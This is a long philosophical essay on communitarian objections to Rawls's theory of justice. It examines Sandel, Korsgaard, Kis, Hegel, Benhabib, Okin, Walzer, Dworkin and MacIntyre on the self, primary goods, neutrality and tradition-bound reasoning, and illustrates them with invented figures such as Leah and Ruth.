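Rawls replied to Sandel in 1985 in *Justice As Fairness*, where he calls the original position a device of representation, meaning a way to model the restrictions that we think should apply to arguments about justice. For example, we think that belonging to a religion is not a good reason to expect others to accept institutions that favour its members. To model this conviction, Rawls has the parties choose without knowing anyone's religion. Their ignorance represents a view about which reasons are acceptable, and it implies nothing about whether Leah would be the same person without her faith. Rawls compares reasoning in the original position to playing Monopoly, which does not commit the players to thinking that they are landlords. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he instead compares it to acting a part, since an actor can play Macbeth without believing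 that he is a king.

Rawls also allows for attachments like Leah's. He distinguishes a citizen's public identity, meaning her legal standing and rights, from her nonpublic identity, which includes the convictions and loyalties that shape her life. If Leah lost her faith, she would still own her house and have the right to vote. Yet she might say she was no longer the same person, and Rawls thinks we understand what such a remark means. Saul of Tarsus became Paul the Apostle without any change in his public identity. Rawls accepts that people may find it "simply unthinkable" to view themselves apart from certain commitments, and that they might see no point in carrying on without them.

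This is a good reply to anyone who infers a theory of the self from what the parties do not know. Sandel answers that he never relied on that inference. His objection concerns what Rawls says about actual people in the last part of *A Theory of Justice*, and he points out that some of Rawls's defenders read those passages the same way. Rawls doubts that the passages call for Sandel's reading, but he says it matters only whether someone can understand the theory without that reading.

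The comparison with games and plays is also limited, because a player's debts in Monopoly end with the game, whereas Leah is supposed to live under the principles that the parties choose. The design of their situation must therefore correspond to something about her. Rawls answers that it corresponds to how citizens of a democracy regard one another when they discuss questions of justice. He can then hold that the right is prior to the good without claiming that the self is prior to its ends, which removes the first step of Sandel's argument. But Rawls now has to explain why Leah should think of herself in this way in politics if she does not do so anywhere else.

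### Changing one attachment at a time

Other liberals tried to keep more of Rawls's original picture. In *Liberalism, Community and Culture* (1989), Will Kymlicka argues that liberals need not believe in a self that we could find by removing all its ends. They need only claim that no end is beyond re-examination. Leah can question her religious beliefs while relying on her love for her father and her respect for honesty, and later use the beliefs she still holds to question how much she owes her father. At each stage she compares one life full of commitments with another, so she never has to examine all her commitments at once from a standpoint without any.

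Sandel can accept much of this, since he allows that people who reflect on their attachments may redraw the boundaries of their own identity. Kymlicka replies that this leaves the two of them little to disagree about, because a liberal asks only that people be free to reconsider their way of life. They still differ over what reflection involves. Sandel describes it mainly as finding out who we already are, while Kymlicka thinks we can also judge that what we find is not worth keeping. Leah may discover that obedience to her father runs deep in her and still decide that she has obeyed him too much. Kymlicka's account is more plausible here, because discovering something about oneself does not settle what to do about it.

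His account does not justify the veil of ignorance, which hides all of a person's ends at once, but it combines well with it. A party who does not know whether Leah will keep her faith has a reason to protect both her freedom to practise it and her freedom to leave. This gives some protection to each of her possible later selves, and none of them has to be a self without ends.

The American political theorist Amy Gutmann made a broader complaint in *Communitarian Critics of Liberalism* (1985). She argued that Sandel offers a false dichotomy, in which either our identity is independent of our ends and we are wholly free to choose our lives, or our community forms our identity and its ends simply bind us. Most people are somewhere in between. Leah didn't choose her tradition, but she can argue with her rabbi about what it demands. Gutmann also denied that a political conclusion follows from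 a theory of identity alone. Leah's neighbours may have equally deep convictions that are incompatible with hers, which gives her a strong reason to want religious liberty.

Dagger (1999), in *The Sandelian Republic and the Encumbered Self*, raises a similar worry about Sandel's later work. He argues that Sandel's attack on the unencumbered self and his appeal to the obligations of membership threaten liberal principles on which Sandel implicitly relies. Someone has to be able to say when a community asks too much of its members, and Sandel does not want to leave this to prevailing opinion. Sandel dislikes the word "communitarian" because it suggests that rights should depend on whatever values a community holds.

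Sandel's objection does not depend on the extreme alternative that Gutmann attributes to him. If even a few of Leah's duties come from attachments she did not choose, it is a mistake to describe a moral person as someone who has chosen all her ends. But this more modest claim does not settle whether institutions should treat her as free to change her ends.

### Practical identity

Christine Korsgaard's reply is more ambitious, because she starts from attachments like Leah's and tries to derive a Kantian conclusion from them. In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), she defines a practical identity as a description under which you value yourself and find your life worth living and your actions worth undertaking. Being someone's daughter, a Jew, a citizen or an engineer can be a practical identity. Korsgaard agrees with Sandel that such identities give people reasons and obligations, and that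 people who violate the deepest of them lose themselves.

Korsgaard starts from the fact that human beings can step back from a desire and ask whether to act on it. To answer, they need reasons, which their practical identities supply. Leah, for example, gets up at night because her father is calling and she is his daughter. Most of these identities are contingent. Leah might have had other parents, and she could give up her religion. But without any practical identity, she would have no reason to do one thing rather than another. She needs some such identity because she is human, which for Korsgaard means being a reflective animal that needs reasons to act. So if Leah treats her particular identities as sources of reasons, she also values her own humanity. Korsgaard further argues that reasons are essentially public, so Leah cannot consistently value humanity in herself and disregard it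 in others.

If the argument works, Leah can criticise a duty without pretending to have no attachments. Her role as a daughter cannot require her to help her father abuse someone, since her commitment to that role also commits her to valuing the victim. The philosopher G. A. Cohen tested this argument in a commentary in Korsgaard's book by imagining a member of the Mafia who sincerely lives by a code of strength and honour, and asking whether his identity obliges him to do terrible things. Korsgaard answered that it does, but that he has a deeper obligation to give up the role.

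Korsgaard's answer depends on the move from valuing oneself to valuing everyone, which many philosophers doubt. The mafioso may think that his humanity matters to him and that other people's matters only to them. Leah could object earlier in the argument, because she believes that she must honour her father because God commands it, not because she needs an identity to live by. Korsgaard would trace the command's authority to Leah's own reflective endorsement, but a believer may think that Leah endorses the command because it already has authority. Sandel could make the same complaint, since Korsgaard starts from unchosen ties but ends by locating their authority in the individual will.

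Korsgaard nevertheless weakens the second step of Sandel's main argument. She describes humanity as a practical identity that people have alongside their other identities, so a person can take a standpoint shared with strangers and still be someone's daughter. But valuing everyone's humanity does not settle how a society should distribute income. Rawls also could not make her argument the public basis of his later theory, because it is a view about the source of all value that many religious citizens would reject.

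### Setting moral beliefs aside in politics

Rawls's later theory lets Leah regard her religious duties as part of who she is, as long as she sets them aside when she argues about basic justice as a citizen. Rawls calls this conception of the citizen political and draws it from the public culture of democracies. Sandel replies that deciding to set moral beliefs aside is itself a substantive moral choice. He first made this argument in his 1994 review, and a version of it appears in *A Response to Rawls' Political Liberalism*, the new closing chapter of his book's second edition.

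One of Sandel's complaints is about how politics would treat Leah's religious duties. Suppose she asks not to work on Saturdays because of such a duty, and a colleague wants the same day off to go skiing. Rawls says that, for political purposes, citizens' claims have weight because citizens make them, even if the citizens trace them to a religious duty. Sandel objects that Leah's duty then counts as just one more thing that somebody wants. This is too strong, because Rawls's parties give freedom of conscience priority over income on the grounds that the person they represent may have convictions she cannot trade away. But Sandel also asks why religious claims deserve more respect than other equally strong preferences. Rawls can point to how believers regard their duties, but he cannot say they are right to regard them that way.

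Rawls sets religious and moral doctrines aside because reasonable people will always disagree about them. Sandel answers that people disagree about justice too. Libertarians reject the difference principle itself, not merely some way of applying it. If Rawls says that careful reflection counts against the libertarians, Sandel agrees, but he thinks reflection can also settle some disputes about the good. For example, he sketches a reply to people who think homosexuality is wrong because it cannot lead to procreation. They have to explain why they accept sex between infertile couples. He concludes that since we can reason about such matters, disagreement alone gives the state no reason to be neutral.

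Rawls eventually allowed that reasonable citizens may reject the difference principle, but he was firmer about the basic liberties. His followers can add that a society must have some rules of property, so it must take a position on distribution, but it need not decide whether the Sabbath is holy. This is a strong defence of neutrality when the law can leave a question open, which it cannot do in Sandel's best examples.

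In his 1858 debates with Abraham Lincoln, Stephen Douglas argued that national policy should be neutral about slavery. He thought Americans would never agree on whether it was wrong, so each territory should decide for itself, and that the alternative might be civil war. Douglas said he did not care whether slavery was "voted up or voted down." Lincoln replied that only someone who saw nothing wrong in slavery could say this. Sandel takes Lincoln to mean that Douglas's supposed neutrality already assumed an answer to the moral question.

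Rawls has a convincing reply to the comparison with Douglas. His theory sets aside religious and philosophical doctrines but not justice, and he says that a political conception of justice is a moral conception. No party in the original position would accept slavery, because that party might represent a slave. In *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited* (1997), Rawls argued that Lincoln's position was reasonable and Douglas's was not, because slavery violates the equal basic liberties.

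Sandel anticipates a reply of this kind and asks where the idea of equal citizenship comes from. An appeal to American political culture works today, after the Civil War and the civil rights movement, but it was harder to make in 1858. The Constitution then required the return of fugitive slaves and counted three-fifths of the slave population when apportioning seats in Congress, and the Supreme Court had ruled that African-Americans were not citizens. Rawls can point to the Declaration of Independence, and he had already written that a public culture may be "of two minds even at a very deep level." But such a culture does not determine which view to follow. Rawls has to make the moral judgement that equality is the better idea, and he cannot support it merely by reporting what Americans believed.

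The abolitionists made that judgement in religious terms, calling slavery a sin. Rawls's ideal of public reason requires citizens to argue about basic justice only from values that all can reasonably accept. In *Political Liberalism*, he said that the abolitionists did not violate this ideal, provided they thought religious arguments were needed to bring about a society governed by such values. Sandel found this puzzling, because the abolitionists meant what they said and did not want to remove religion from politics. In 1997 Rawls relaxed the restriction, allowing citizens to introduce religious arguments at any time, as long as someone offers properly political reasons in due course. Leah may therefore quote scripture in a campaign for better care of the elderly, if she or her allies can also defend that goal in terms that other citizens share.

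Abortion is a harder case for Rawls than slavery. Sandel supports abortion rights and thinks an early abortion differs in a morally relevant way from killing a child. But he denies that anyone can defend those rights while staying neutral about the moral status of the fetus. If the Catholic Church is right that a fetus has the moral standing of a child, a defender of toleration and women's equality must explain why these values justify what would be, by Sandel's figure, about 1.5 million civilian deaths a year.

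Rawls can reply that citizens should settle the law by weighing political values, including respect for human life and the equality of women, and that Catholics may argue and vote for a different balance. He can add that a woman who has an abortion under a permissive law does not force a Catholic to have one. That last reply assumes that the fetus is not another person whom the law should protect. The original position cannot establish this, because the parties represent citizens and someone must already have decided who counts as one. An enslaved person plainly has the capacities that Rawls attributes to citizens, which is why his theory condemns slavery so clearly. But the parties cannot determine whether a being that does not yet have those capacities is owed the same protection, and limiting what they know about themselves does not help.

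## Whether the choosers' interests are neutral

The parties in the original position do not know the aims of the people they choose for, so they judge principles by the primary goods each would provide. Rawls's list of these goods must be definite enough to guide a choice, for instance between religious freedom and an established church. It must also not favour some citizens' aims over others', because the veil of ignorance hides those aims partly to prevent such favouritism.

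### The thin theory of the good

Rawls supports the list with his "thin theory of the good". It is thin because it describes how a rational person pursues aims but leaves almost entirely open which aims to have. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, rational people take effective means to their ends, prefer plans that achieve more of those ends, and choose the way that is more likely to succeed. They consider their lives as a whole and don't care less about a later year just because it is later. A person's good is the plan of life she would choose by these standards if she had full knowledge of her circumstances, abilities and interests, and knew each plan's chance of success. Rawls thus uses an idealised procedure even to define what is good for one individual.

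In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls imagines a man whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass in parks and on lawns. He accepts the odd conclusion that counting grass is this man's good if no other plan would suit him better. Rawls adds one psychological generalisation, the Aristotelian principle, that people usually enjoy an activity more as they get better at it and as it becomes more complex. For example, someone who plays both chess and draughts well will normally prefer chess. The parties know this principle, so they want institutions under which people can develop their talents.

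Rawls's argument from rational plans to primary goods depends on the claim that people with different plans need similar means. The man who counts grass needs the freedom to spend his days in the park, something to live on, and enough confidence not to give up when people laugh at him. A scientist and a missionary need much the same things. A party who knows only that a citizen has some rational plan should therefore secure as large a share of these goods as possible for that citizen.

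Kis (2002), in *Behind the Veil of Ignorance*, objects that the parties can be sure they should maximise the primary goods only if nobody has overriding convictions that conflict with having more of them. If some people did have such convictions, maximising the goods on their behalf would be a mistake, and the veil would prevent the parties from knowing when they were making it. Yet Rawls says he assumes nothing about people's conceptions of the good except that they are rational long-term plans.

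A defender of Rawls might accept less certainty, since a trustee who knows nothing about a client can still sensibly provide what most clients find useful. But this fits poorly with Rawls's argument for religious liberty, in which a party must not gamble with convictions that people regard as absolutely binding. A party who accepted the list of primary goods because it suits most people would be taking a similar gamble with those it does not suit.

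### A career and a religious community

Thomas Nagel in *Rawls on Justice* and Adina Schwartz in *Moral Neutrality and Primary Goods* argued in 1973 that the list of primary goods is biased towards individualism. Nagel accepted that these goods help with many individual plans of life, but thought they were less useful to people who believe that a good life is possible only in a particular kind of society. According to Piper's *Rawls's Instrumentalism*, Nagel warned that the parties might commit themselves to arrangements that would turn out, once the veil lifts, to violate their deepest convictions. Schwartz gave the example of a person who discovers that she is a socialist and who cannot accept a society based on a preference for more wealth.

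Two invented examples illustrate the contrast. Daniel leaves school at sixteen and wants to build a furniture business. He needs a free choice of occupation, contracts that courts will enforce, and money to invest. Almost any increase in his primary goods brings him closer to what he wants, whatever his neighbours believe. Ruth belongs to a religious community of a hundred adults who farm land in common, pray together every day and teach their own children. She values a life with people who share her faith and her work, which she can't have alone.

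Suppose that economic reforms raise wages outside the community from 20 to 35. Forty of the younger members leave. The remaining sixty cannot run both the farm and the school, so they sell the land and separate. Ruth takes a job that pays 35. She still has all her liberties, her opportunities are wider, and her income has risen by three-quarters. She is better off in primary goods, but she has lost what mattered most to her.

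Rawls's reply that nobody has to accept a larger share of wealth does not help Ruth. She could give away 15 of her 35 and the community would still be gone, because it broke up when other people's opportunities improved. Rawls gave a better reply in *Fairness to Goodness* (1975), where he pointed out that people can hold wealth through associations such as churches. A richer community could have hired farm workers and teachers. Primary goods are therefore useful for communal lives too, though less so, since Ruth could not hire people to share her faith.

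Kis finds a similar bias in Rawls's account of self-respect. Rawls thinks the main social sources of self-respect are equal citizenship and freely joined associations whose members appreciate one another's efforts. Kis imagines a critic who thinks people should base their self-respect on belonging to a community and its traditions, not on plans they have chosen. Psychologists could not settle this dispute by measuring which source makes people more confident, because the critic's claim is about which source is appropriate.

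Piper argues that critics such as Nagel and Schwartz treat the parties as real people with continuous mental lives, who will live in the society they choose and may regret the choice. Rawls's parties are not people of that kind, but the objections do not depend on assuming that they are, because a trustee can represent someone badly without ever becoming that person.

A different reply appeals to the responsibility of the people who left. Kymlicka argued in a 1989 article that how hard a way of life is to maintain properly depends on how many others freely choose to share it. On this view, the forty who left had as much right to choose as Ruth, and she had no claim to their company. Kis answers that free choices can produce a society that nobody chose. He describes people who support one another through gifts. In a good year, some sell their surplus at a market instead of giving it away,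 each expecting the rest to go on sharing. When enough people do this, the network of gifts collapses, and anyone who has a bad harvest must borrow. Kis adds that people who refuse to join a small commune inside a market society have not rejected a fully communal society, where communal life might be much easier.

Kis objects only to treating the success of markets as proof that the list was neutral. He does not favour communalism himself, and thinks its supporters are wrong to want constitutional limits on ownership. Kymlicka still gives a good reason for letting the forty leave, which is that people should be free to choose how they live and should bear the consequences of unpopular choices. This reason supports the fairness of the list but does not make it neutral, because people who value communal life above individual choice may reject that view of responsibility.

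One could also ask whether Ruth would be worse off in a society that suits Daniel than Daniel would be in one that suits Ruth. Kis argues that nobody can compare their burdens without first deciding whose idea of self-respect is right. Liberals can answer that the law in Daniel's society would at least let Ruth try to found another community, whereas in Ruth's society Daniel could not own and sell a business outright, because his relatives and neighbours would have claims on its property. This is a real advantage of the liberal society, but Ruth may care less about what the law lets her attempt than about whether the attempt can succeed.

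### How social life forms needs

Nagel and Schwartz argue that Rawls's list of primary goods suits some lives better than others, and Hegel's account of economic life gives a reason to expect this of any such list. In the *Philosophy of Right*, Hegel describes a "system of needs", the network of work and exchange through which people in a modern society satisfy one another's wants. He accepts that everyone needs food, drink and clothing, but argues that human beings keep dividing their needs into more specific ones, while nature sets narrow limits to what an animal needs. A need for food becomes a need for particular dishes, and then for the ovens and pans to cook them. People come to judge by taste and usefulness, until "it is no longer need but opinion which has to be satisfied."

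Other people supply many of these opinions. Hegel observes that there is no limit to what the English call comfort, because someone, usually hoping to make a profit, can always show you that your present comfort is really discomfort. He adds that we depend on others for the means to satisfy our needs and so have to accept their views, for instance about dress and mealtimes. The wish to be equal to others creates new needs, and so does the wish to stand out from them. Even people who reject all this are shaped by it. Hegel considers Diogenes, the Greek philosopher who lived with almost no possessions, a product of Athenian luxury, because the way of life he protested against determined the form of his protest.

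These observations apply to the primary goods. Money is an all-purpose means only where most things are for sale. In a village where people get help with the harvest because they have helped their neighbours, a good reputation may be worth more than savings. Wealth also presupposes property, and Avineri (1972) emphasises that for Hegel property rests on social consensus, not mere possession. Opportunities are usually chances to hold positions that a particular division of labour has created. Hegel says that we can properly speak of "man" in general, as opposed to a family member or a legal person, only from the standpoint of needs. A Hegelian can therefore suspect that Rawls's citizen, who wants more all-purpose means whatever her plan, is a generalised member of a market society. Walzer later made a related point about what particular goods mean to the people who share them.

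This objection draws on Hegel's view of the will, which Pinkard explains in *Should Hegelian Political Philosophy Jettison the Absolute?* On this view, people can step back from any option, but this ability does not tell them how to choose. They need some content that does not follow from the mere idea of a self-conscious chooser, and on Pinkard's reading that content has to come from life with other people. If Rawls removed everything social from the parties' interests, they would have almost no basis for choosing.

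Rawls accepts much of the Hegelian objection. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks that without society people would have only undeveloped capacities, even for reasoning and language, and that the social bases of self-respect depend on history and culture. He hides people's actual desires from the parties because institutions shape those desires. Hegel's argument implies that the primary goods he uses instead also have a social history, so the parties cannot use them as a standard prior to all institutions.

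But a need can have a social origin and still be important to almost everyone. Schools, offices and written laws created the need to read, and a person who cannot read in a modern country is badly off whether she wants to be a banker or a nun. Some needs do not depend on modern institutions. Hobbes thought that nearly any good life requires personal security, and neither Ruth nor Daniel would disagree. But needs this general give the parties no reason to choose Rawls's principles over rivals such as utilitarianism, since a utilitarian government would also protect its citizens from violence. To choose between them, the parties have to care about more specific goods, and those depend more on how a society works.

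Hegel does not fully agree with Ruth either. He criticises Plato's *Republic* for abolishing private property among its rulers and leaving individuals no choice of social position, and he thinks modern people have a right to pursue their own aims. He denies that a life confined to simple natural needs would be free. He worries instead that in a market luxury and poverty grow together, and a poor person finds that other people already own everything he needs. Hegel can therefore value most of the goods on Rawls's list while denying that anyone could identify them before knowing what kind of society they were for.

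### Taking another person's place

Seyla Benhabib objects to how little the parties know about one another's needs. In *The Generalized and the Concrete Other*, she draws on a dispute between the psychologists Lawrence Kohlberg and Carol Gilligan to develop a feminist contribution to moral philosophy. Kohlberg ranked people's moral reasoning in stages, with impartial principles of justice at the top. Gilligan replied that his scale undervalued reasoning about care and responsibility in particular relationships, which she associated more with women.

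Benhabib distinguishes two ways of regarding another person, say Ruth. I can see her as a generalised other, a rational being with the same rights and duties as me, or as a concrete other, an individual with her own history, needs and emotions. Benhabib argues that Rawls and Kohlberg ask us to take the standpoint of others but allow us to know only the generalised other. To take Ruth's standpoint, I have to know how her situation looks to her and how it differs from mine. Behind the veil, I know only what is true of every citizen, so when I put myself in Ruth's place I find the same wants I already had, and the exchange has no content. Sandel objected that the parties are not distinct selves. Benhabib's argument applies even if they are, because a party could know that someone else exists without knowing anything that would make her point of view different.

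Suppose a government plans to flood a valley for a reservoir and offers every landowner the market price. Daniel can move his workshop and may make a profit. Ruth's community would lose the graves of its founders and might not find land where it could stay together. The offer treats Daniel and Ruth alike as owners, and someone would have to ask Ruth what she was losing to see why it may be unfair. Rawls can reply that his imagined legislators, unlike the parties, know general facts about their society, which could include the fact that communities like hers exist. This is a good reply about the reservoir, but the legislators apply principles that measure the position of the least advantaged in primary goods, and the parties chose that measure before anyone could object to it.

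Benhabib wants to keep equal rights. She thinks respect for the generalised other is necessary but insufficient, and that real people also have to explain their needs to one another in discussion. She calls this view interactive universalism.

Susan Moller Okin, another feminist political theorist, defended the veil against this kind of criticism in *Justice, Gender, and the Family* (1989). She agreed that nobody can reason as a person without characteristics, but argued that a party who might represent anyone has to think from the position of everybody, taking each in turn. The party must ask what it would mean to live under a principle as, for example, a single mother or a man who cannot walk. Rawls does not make the parties benevolent, but because they don't know their own positions, even self-interested parties cannot ignore the positions of others. Okin recalled a cartoon in which three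 elderly male judges are astonished to find themselves pregnant, and one suggests that they reconsider their decision.

She used this reading to criticise Rawls himself. In 1971 he had suggested treating the parties as heads of families so that they would care about the next generation. Jane English and others objected, and he later replaced this suggestion with the assumption that earlier generations had followed the principles the parties choose. Okin thought the heads-of-families version had hidden injustice inside the household. A party who might turn out to be a wife with no paid work, having given it up to raise children, would worry about her situation after a divorce. Among other things, Okin proposed that when one partner earns the money and the other does the unpaid work, both should have an equal legal right to the earnings.

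Okin's reading convincingly answers the charge that taking another's place has no content. The parties know general facts about psychology and society, so they can consider many detailed kinds of life without knowing which one they represent. But the person actually reasoning is a reader with limited experience, and someone who has never lived in a religious community may imagine Ruth's life badly. Okin accepts that we have to listen carefully to people whose lives differ from ours. The discussion Benhabib calls for is then an indispensable source of knowledge, even if it doesn't replace the veil.

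Okin's reading also makes the problem of neutrality harder to avoid. A party who has vividly imagined both Ruth's loss and Daniel's gain when wages rise still has to compare them. If the party measures them in primary goods, Ruth's loss does not count, however well the party has imagined it. If the party gives that loss some weight, it is counting something that is not on Rawls's list of primary goods.

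### What citizens need

From 1980, Rawls based the list of primary goods on what free and equal citizens need to develop and use their two moral powers, rather than on what every rational person wants. Citizens need freedom of conscience and speech to form and revise their conceptions of the good, and political liberties to act on their sense of justice. The parties also still want to advance the particular plan of the person they represent. Rawls included this new justification in the revised edition of *A Theory of Justice*.

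Defining primary goods by what citizens need, rather than by what everyone wants, removes some counterexamples. A contented hermit who cared nothing for political rights would refute the claim that everyone wants them, but not the claim that citizens need them, just as someone who never votes doesn't show that citizens don't need the vote. The parties can also have an interest in a sense of justice without being moral idealists. They reason that people avoid those who cannot keep fair terms, so anyone without this capacity would miss the benefits of cooperation.

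The power to revise a conception of the good is a more doubtful neutral basis for the list, because some people do not want to use it. Allen Buchanan argued in 1975 that everyone has a reason to want this power. He reasoned that since anyone may be mistaken about what is good, it is rational to want free speech, which helps people discover their mistakes, and wealth, which they can use for new purposes. Kis replies with the example of an ascetic who thinks that, in a world with so much misery, he should give away everything he does not need for bare subsistence. Buchanan's argument implies that the ascetic should save something in case he becomes a hedonist in old age. But his present convictions tell him to give that money away, and he would be ashamed of the later change. He can admit that he might be wrong without saving money in case he changes his mind.

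Rawls does not have to tell the ascetic to save. In his later work, the moral powers describe people as citizens, and the law protects their freedom to change their minds without encouraging them to use it. He takes a similar view of religious communities that want to live apart from modern culture. In *Political Liberalism*, he says that their children must learn that they have freedom of conscience and that leaving a religion is not a crime, but that the state should not try to teach them to value independence in every part of life. He admits that even this limited education may draw some children towards a liberal outlook, and says we may have to accept this with regret.

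The new basis also supports the basic liberties much better than it supports measuring people's prospects by their income. People can form and revise their aims, and act justly, on a modest but secure income, so the moral powers justify only an adequate share. Under the difference principle, however, more income counts as better even when everyone already has enough. To justify this, Rawls has to return to the parties' other interest, in advancing each citizen's particular plan, which is where Ruth and Daniel differ.

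Kis argues that a more neutral list of goods would not solve Rawls's problem. Bruce Ackerman imagined distributing manna, a substance that can turn into any object a person wants. Parties who wanted only manna, Kis says, would have no reason to rank freedom of speech above wealth, since each would be one more form of the same good. They would trade liberty away whenever the exchange brought them more manna. To rank the liberties first, they would need a more specific view of what matters to people, and the doubts about neutrality would return.

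Rawls later distinguished neutrality of aim from neutrality of effect and gave up the second, because he thought no government could ensure that its institutions affect all ways of life equally. His list of primary goods can be neutral in aim, because the state does not adopt it to help one way of life at the expense of another. But it is not neutral in its effects or its starting point, since it assumes that freedom to change one's aims matters more to citizens than protection for the communities they were born into.

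The list is still defensible. A society needs some public measure of how well its members are doing, and Ruth and Daniel cannot use her religion as that measure. Saving her community might have required a law that made it harder for the forty to leave or to keep the higher wages they could earn outside. They would have had strong reasons to object, and Ruth's loss, though serious, does not give her authority over their lives.

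Kis thinks Rawls gave up too much in his later position. *Political Liberalism* is addressed to citizens of constitutional democracies who already regard one another as free and equal. On Kis's view, Rawls can therefore no longer argue that such democracies are better than other political systems. This follows if Rawls is only reporting what those citizens believe. He could instead argue that people everywhere ought to have the freedom to revise their aims, and then use the list to criticise a society that punishes people for leaving their religion. But a defender of that society may reject the value of this freedom, and Rawls could not reply that the parties' interests were neutral between their views.

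## Whether standards of justice belong to particular traditions

Rawls ended *A Theory of Justice* by claiming that the original position, where the veil of ignorance hides even the history and culture of the parties' society, lets us see human life from the perspective of eternity. Communitarians replied that nobody can reason about justice from that perspective. People argue about justice with words such as "office", "need" and "desert", which get their meaning from a community's practices, and someone who set all those practices aside would lack the terms needed to argue. This claim about method could be true even if Sandel were wrong about the self, because a person who could stand back from every attachment would still need a language to think in.

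### What goods mean

In *Spheres of Justice* (1983), Walzer starts with the goods that people divide. He argues that people make these goods together and give them a meaning, rather than finding them ready-made and then looking for a rule for sharing them. Bread, for example, can be food, the body of Christ or part of the Sabbath meal, and Walzer thinks it is not obvious which use should come first if they conflicted.

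Walzer argues that people who understand what a good means also know roughly how to distribute it. If a prize recognises achievement, giving it to the neediest applicant would turn it into something else. Different goods therefore need different rules, and the rules change as the meanings change. He concludes that no list of primary goods can serve every society, because a list broad enough to cover them all would be too abstract to help people distribute particular goods. A single rule such as the difference principle is also too abstract, because it takes no account of which good people are dividing.

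Each good has what Walzer calls a sphere, in which its own principle applies. Injustice occurs when people use their success in one sphere to take over another. George Pullman, who made railway carriages, built a town around his factory and tried to control his employees' lives as he controlled his machines. Walzer objects to the political power that Pullman's money gave him over his workers, not to his being richer than they were. If wealth bought only commodities, offices went to the talented and voters chose their rulers, different people would do well in different spheres and nobody would dominate the rest. Walzer calls this complex equality.

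Walzer applies the argument to medical care. Medieval Christians provided spiritual care for everyone but not medical care, and the Athenians paid for public drama while doing little for the poor. Modern Americans care a great deal about health and already use taxes to fund medical research, hospitals and treatment for some citizens. Walzer infers that they regard medical care as a need and should therefore provide it to everyone who needs it, regardless of ability to pay. He does not claim that every rich society must do the same.

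Public office follows a different principle. Americans connect it with talent, so selling a post is corrupt, and Walzer argues that racial quotas violate candidates' rights. He adds in *Interpretation and Social Criticism* (1985) that the idea of a career open to talents might not make sense in a society where children took over their parents' work.

In his best-known objection to the veil, from the same lectures, Walzer imagines travellers from different moral cultures who meet in a neutral place, such as outer space, and have to cooperate. They forget their own values and languages and agree on rules. Walzer accepts that the rules may suit them while they are there, but asks why they should follow the same rules at home. He compares the rules to a hotel designed by people who cannot remember their own houses. All the rooms would be alike, unless luxury suites brought in money to improve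 the worst rooms. Walzer says that refugees and exiles need such places, but that most of them want a new home rather than a permanent hotel room.

Walzer calls this comparison a caricature and says it is aimed more at Rawls's followers than at Rawls. The comparison also makes home sound better than it is for many people. A servant whose employer beats her might want the hotel's rules to apply in the house. Rawls's principles are meant for people who already live together, some of whom have good reason to complain about the terms.

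Walzer finds a second version of the procedure more plausible, in which the parties forget their own positions but keep shared values such as liberty and equality. The original position then becomes a model of a morality that already exists. Rawls described his theory in much this way from 1985. Walzer and the later Rawls therefore both start from a public culture, but differ over whether an abstract model is the best way to interpret it.

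### Meanings that people dispute

The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin reviewed *Spheres of Justice* in The New York Review of Books in April 1983. He pointed out that although Americans pay for some medical care through taxes, the middle classes buy much better care than the poor receive. Both facts are part of American practice, so it is unclear why only the first should show what medicine means to Americans. Dworkin thought that if people disagree about how to distribute a good, it has no shared meaning that could settle the matter. He suspected Walzer of assuming that a society which treats medicine partly as a need must treat it entirely as one.

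In his answer, published in The New York Review of Books that July, Walzer distinguished disagreement within a tradition from disagreement between traditions. Americans who argue about affirmative action almost all connect office with talent, and this shared idea gives them something to argue about. To explain how such arguments could have right answers, Walzer borrowed Dworkin's own account of legal reasoning. Dworkin had imagined a judge called Hercules, who decides hard cases by finding the principles that underlie his community's laws. Walzer thought a social critic could interpret a moral culture in the same way.

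Dworkin replied that Hercules looks for principles that fit past decisions and, when several sets fit about equally well, chooses the one closest to abstract justice. Walzer could not adopt this method without giving up his claim that justice depends on local meanings. Dworkin offered three interpretations of the American record on medicine. Medicine might be distributed by the market, with some mistaken exceptions, or by need, with some lapses in favour of the rich, or the existing mixture might be exactly what justice requires. He asked what could make one interpretation better than the others.

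Walzer later compared moral interpretation to reading a poem. The best reading makes sense of more of the poem than its rivals do. It may be new, and it is not an average of everyone's opinions. Judging accounts of American medicine by how much they make sense of would exclude some, including any that ignored the public programmes, but it would not settle the choice between Dworkin's second and third interpretations. Someone who prefers the second probably believes that illness gives rich and poor people the same claim to treatment, which is a moral judgement about the practice.

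Walzer can say that the judgement draws on other American values, such as equal citizenship. But where people learned a belief is different from why they hold it. A child may learn from the Declaration of Independence that all people are equal, without later thinking that they are equal because the Declaration says so. In *Local Justice*, published in the London Review of Books, T. M. Scanlon notes that the philosopher Stuart Hampshire, who shared much of Walzer's respect for local values, distinguished customs that people keep simply because the customs are theirs from claims about justice, which people present as defensible by argument. Critics usually need a community's own ideas to persuade it, as Walzer says, but Dworkin is right that they don't offer the community's acceptance of those ideas as proof.

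### Reasoning within a tradition

MacIntyre also makes the broader claim that standards of reasoning belong to traditions. In *After Virtue* (1981), he describes two citizens who disagree about taxes. One has worked hard to buy a small house and help his parents, and thinks new taxes would take what is rightfully his. The other is struck by how arbitrarily wealth is distributed, and wants taxes to correct it. MacIntyre thinks Robert Nozick's theory supports the first citizen and Rawls's the second, and that the two theories share no measure for weighing an entitlement to property against a need. He adds that both theories leave out desert, although each citizen thinks people are not getting what they deserve. On his view, we can judge desert only in a community that agrees on what its members are trying to achieve. The players in an orchestra, for example, can judge who deserves a solo because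 they agree on what good playing is.

In *Whose Justice? Which Rationality?* (1988), MacIntyre argues that what counts as a good reason depends on a tradition, an argument that people carry on over generations and embody in their institutions. He discusses the traditions of Aristotle, Augustine and the Scottish Enlightenment, and says that liberalism, which began as an attempt to escape from tradition, has become one too. If so, a choice behind the veil would express liberal standards and could not neutrally settle disputes between liberals and others. This is a good objection to the claim that the veil is neutral between traditions, but it leaves open whether the liberal standards are correct. The length of the dispute between MacIntyre's two citizens does not prove that nobody can resolve it either, because people who share a tradition also disagree for centuries.

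Taylor explains how people might reason across such differences without a neutral standard. He argues that in practical reasoning people usually compare one outlook with the next, and try to show that the move between them is an improvement because it removes a confusion or takes account of something they had overlooked. For example, a father might regard his daughter's wish to leave home and study as disobedience, and later realise that he was afraid of losing her. He can now explain his earlier anger and why it felt justified, whereas from his earlier outlook he could have explained his present view only as weakness. He has good reason to think that he has learned something, although he has not compared either outlook with a standard independent of both.

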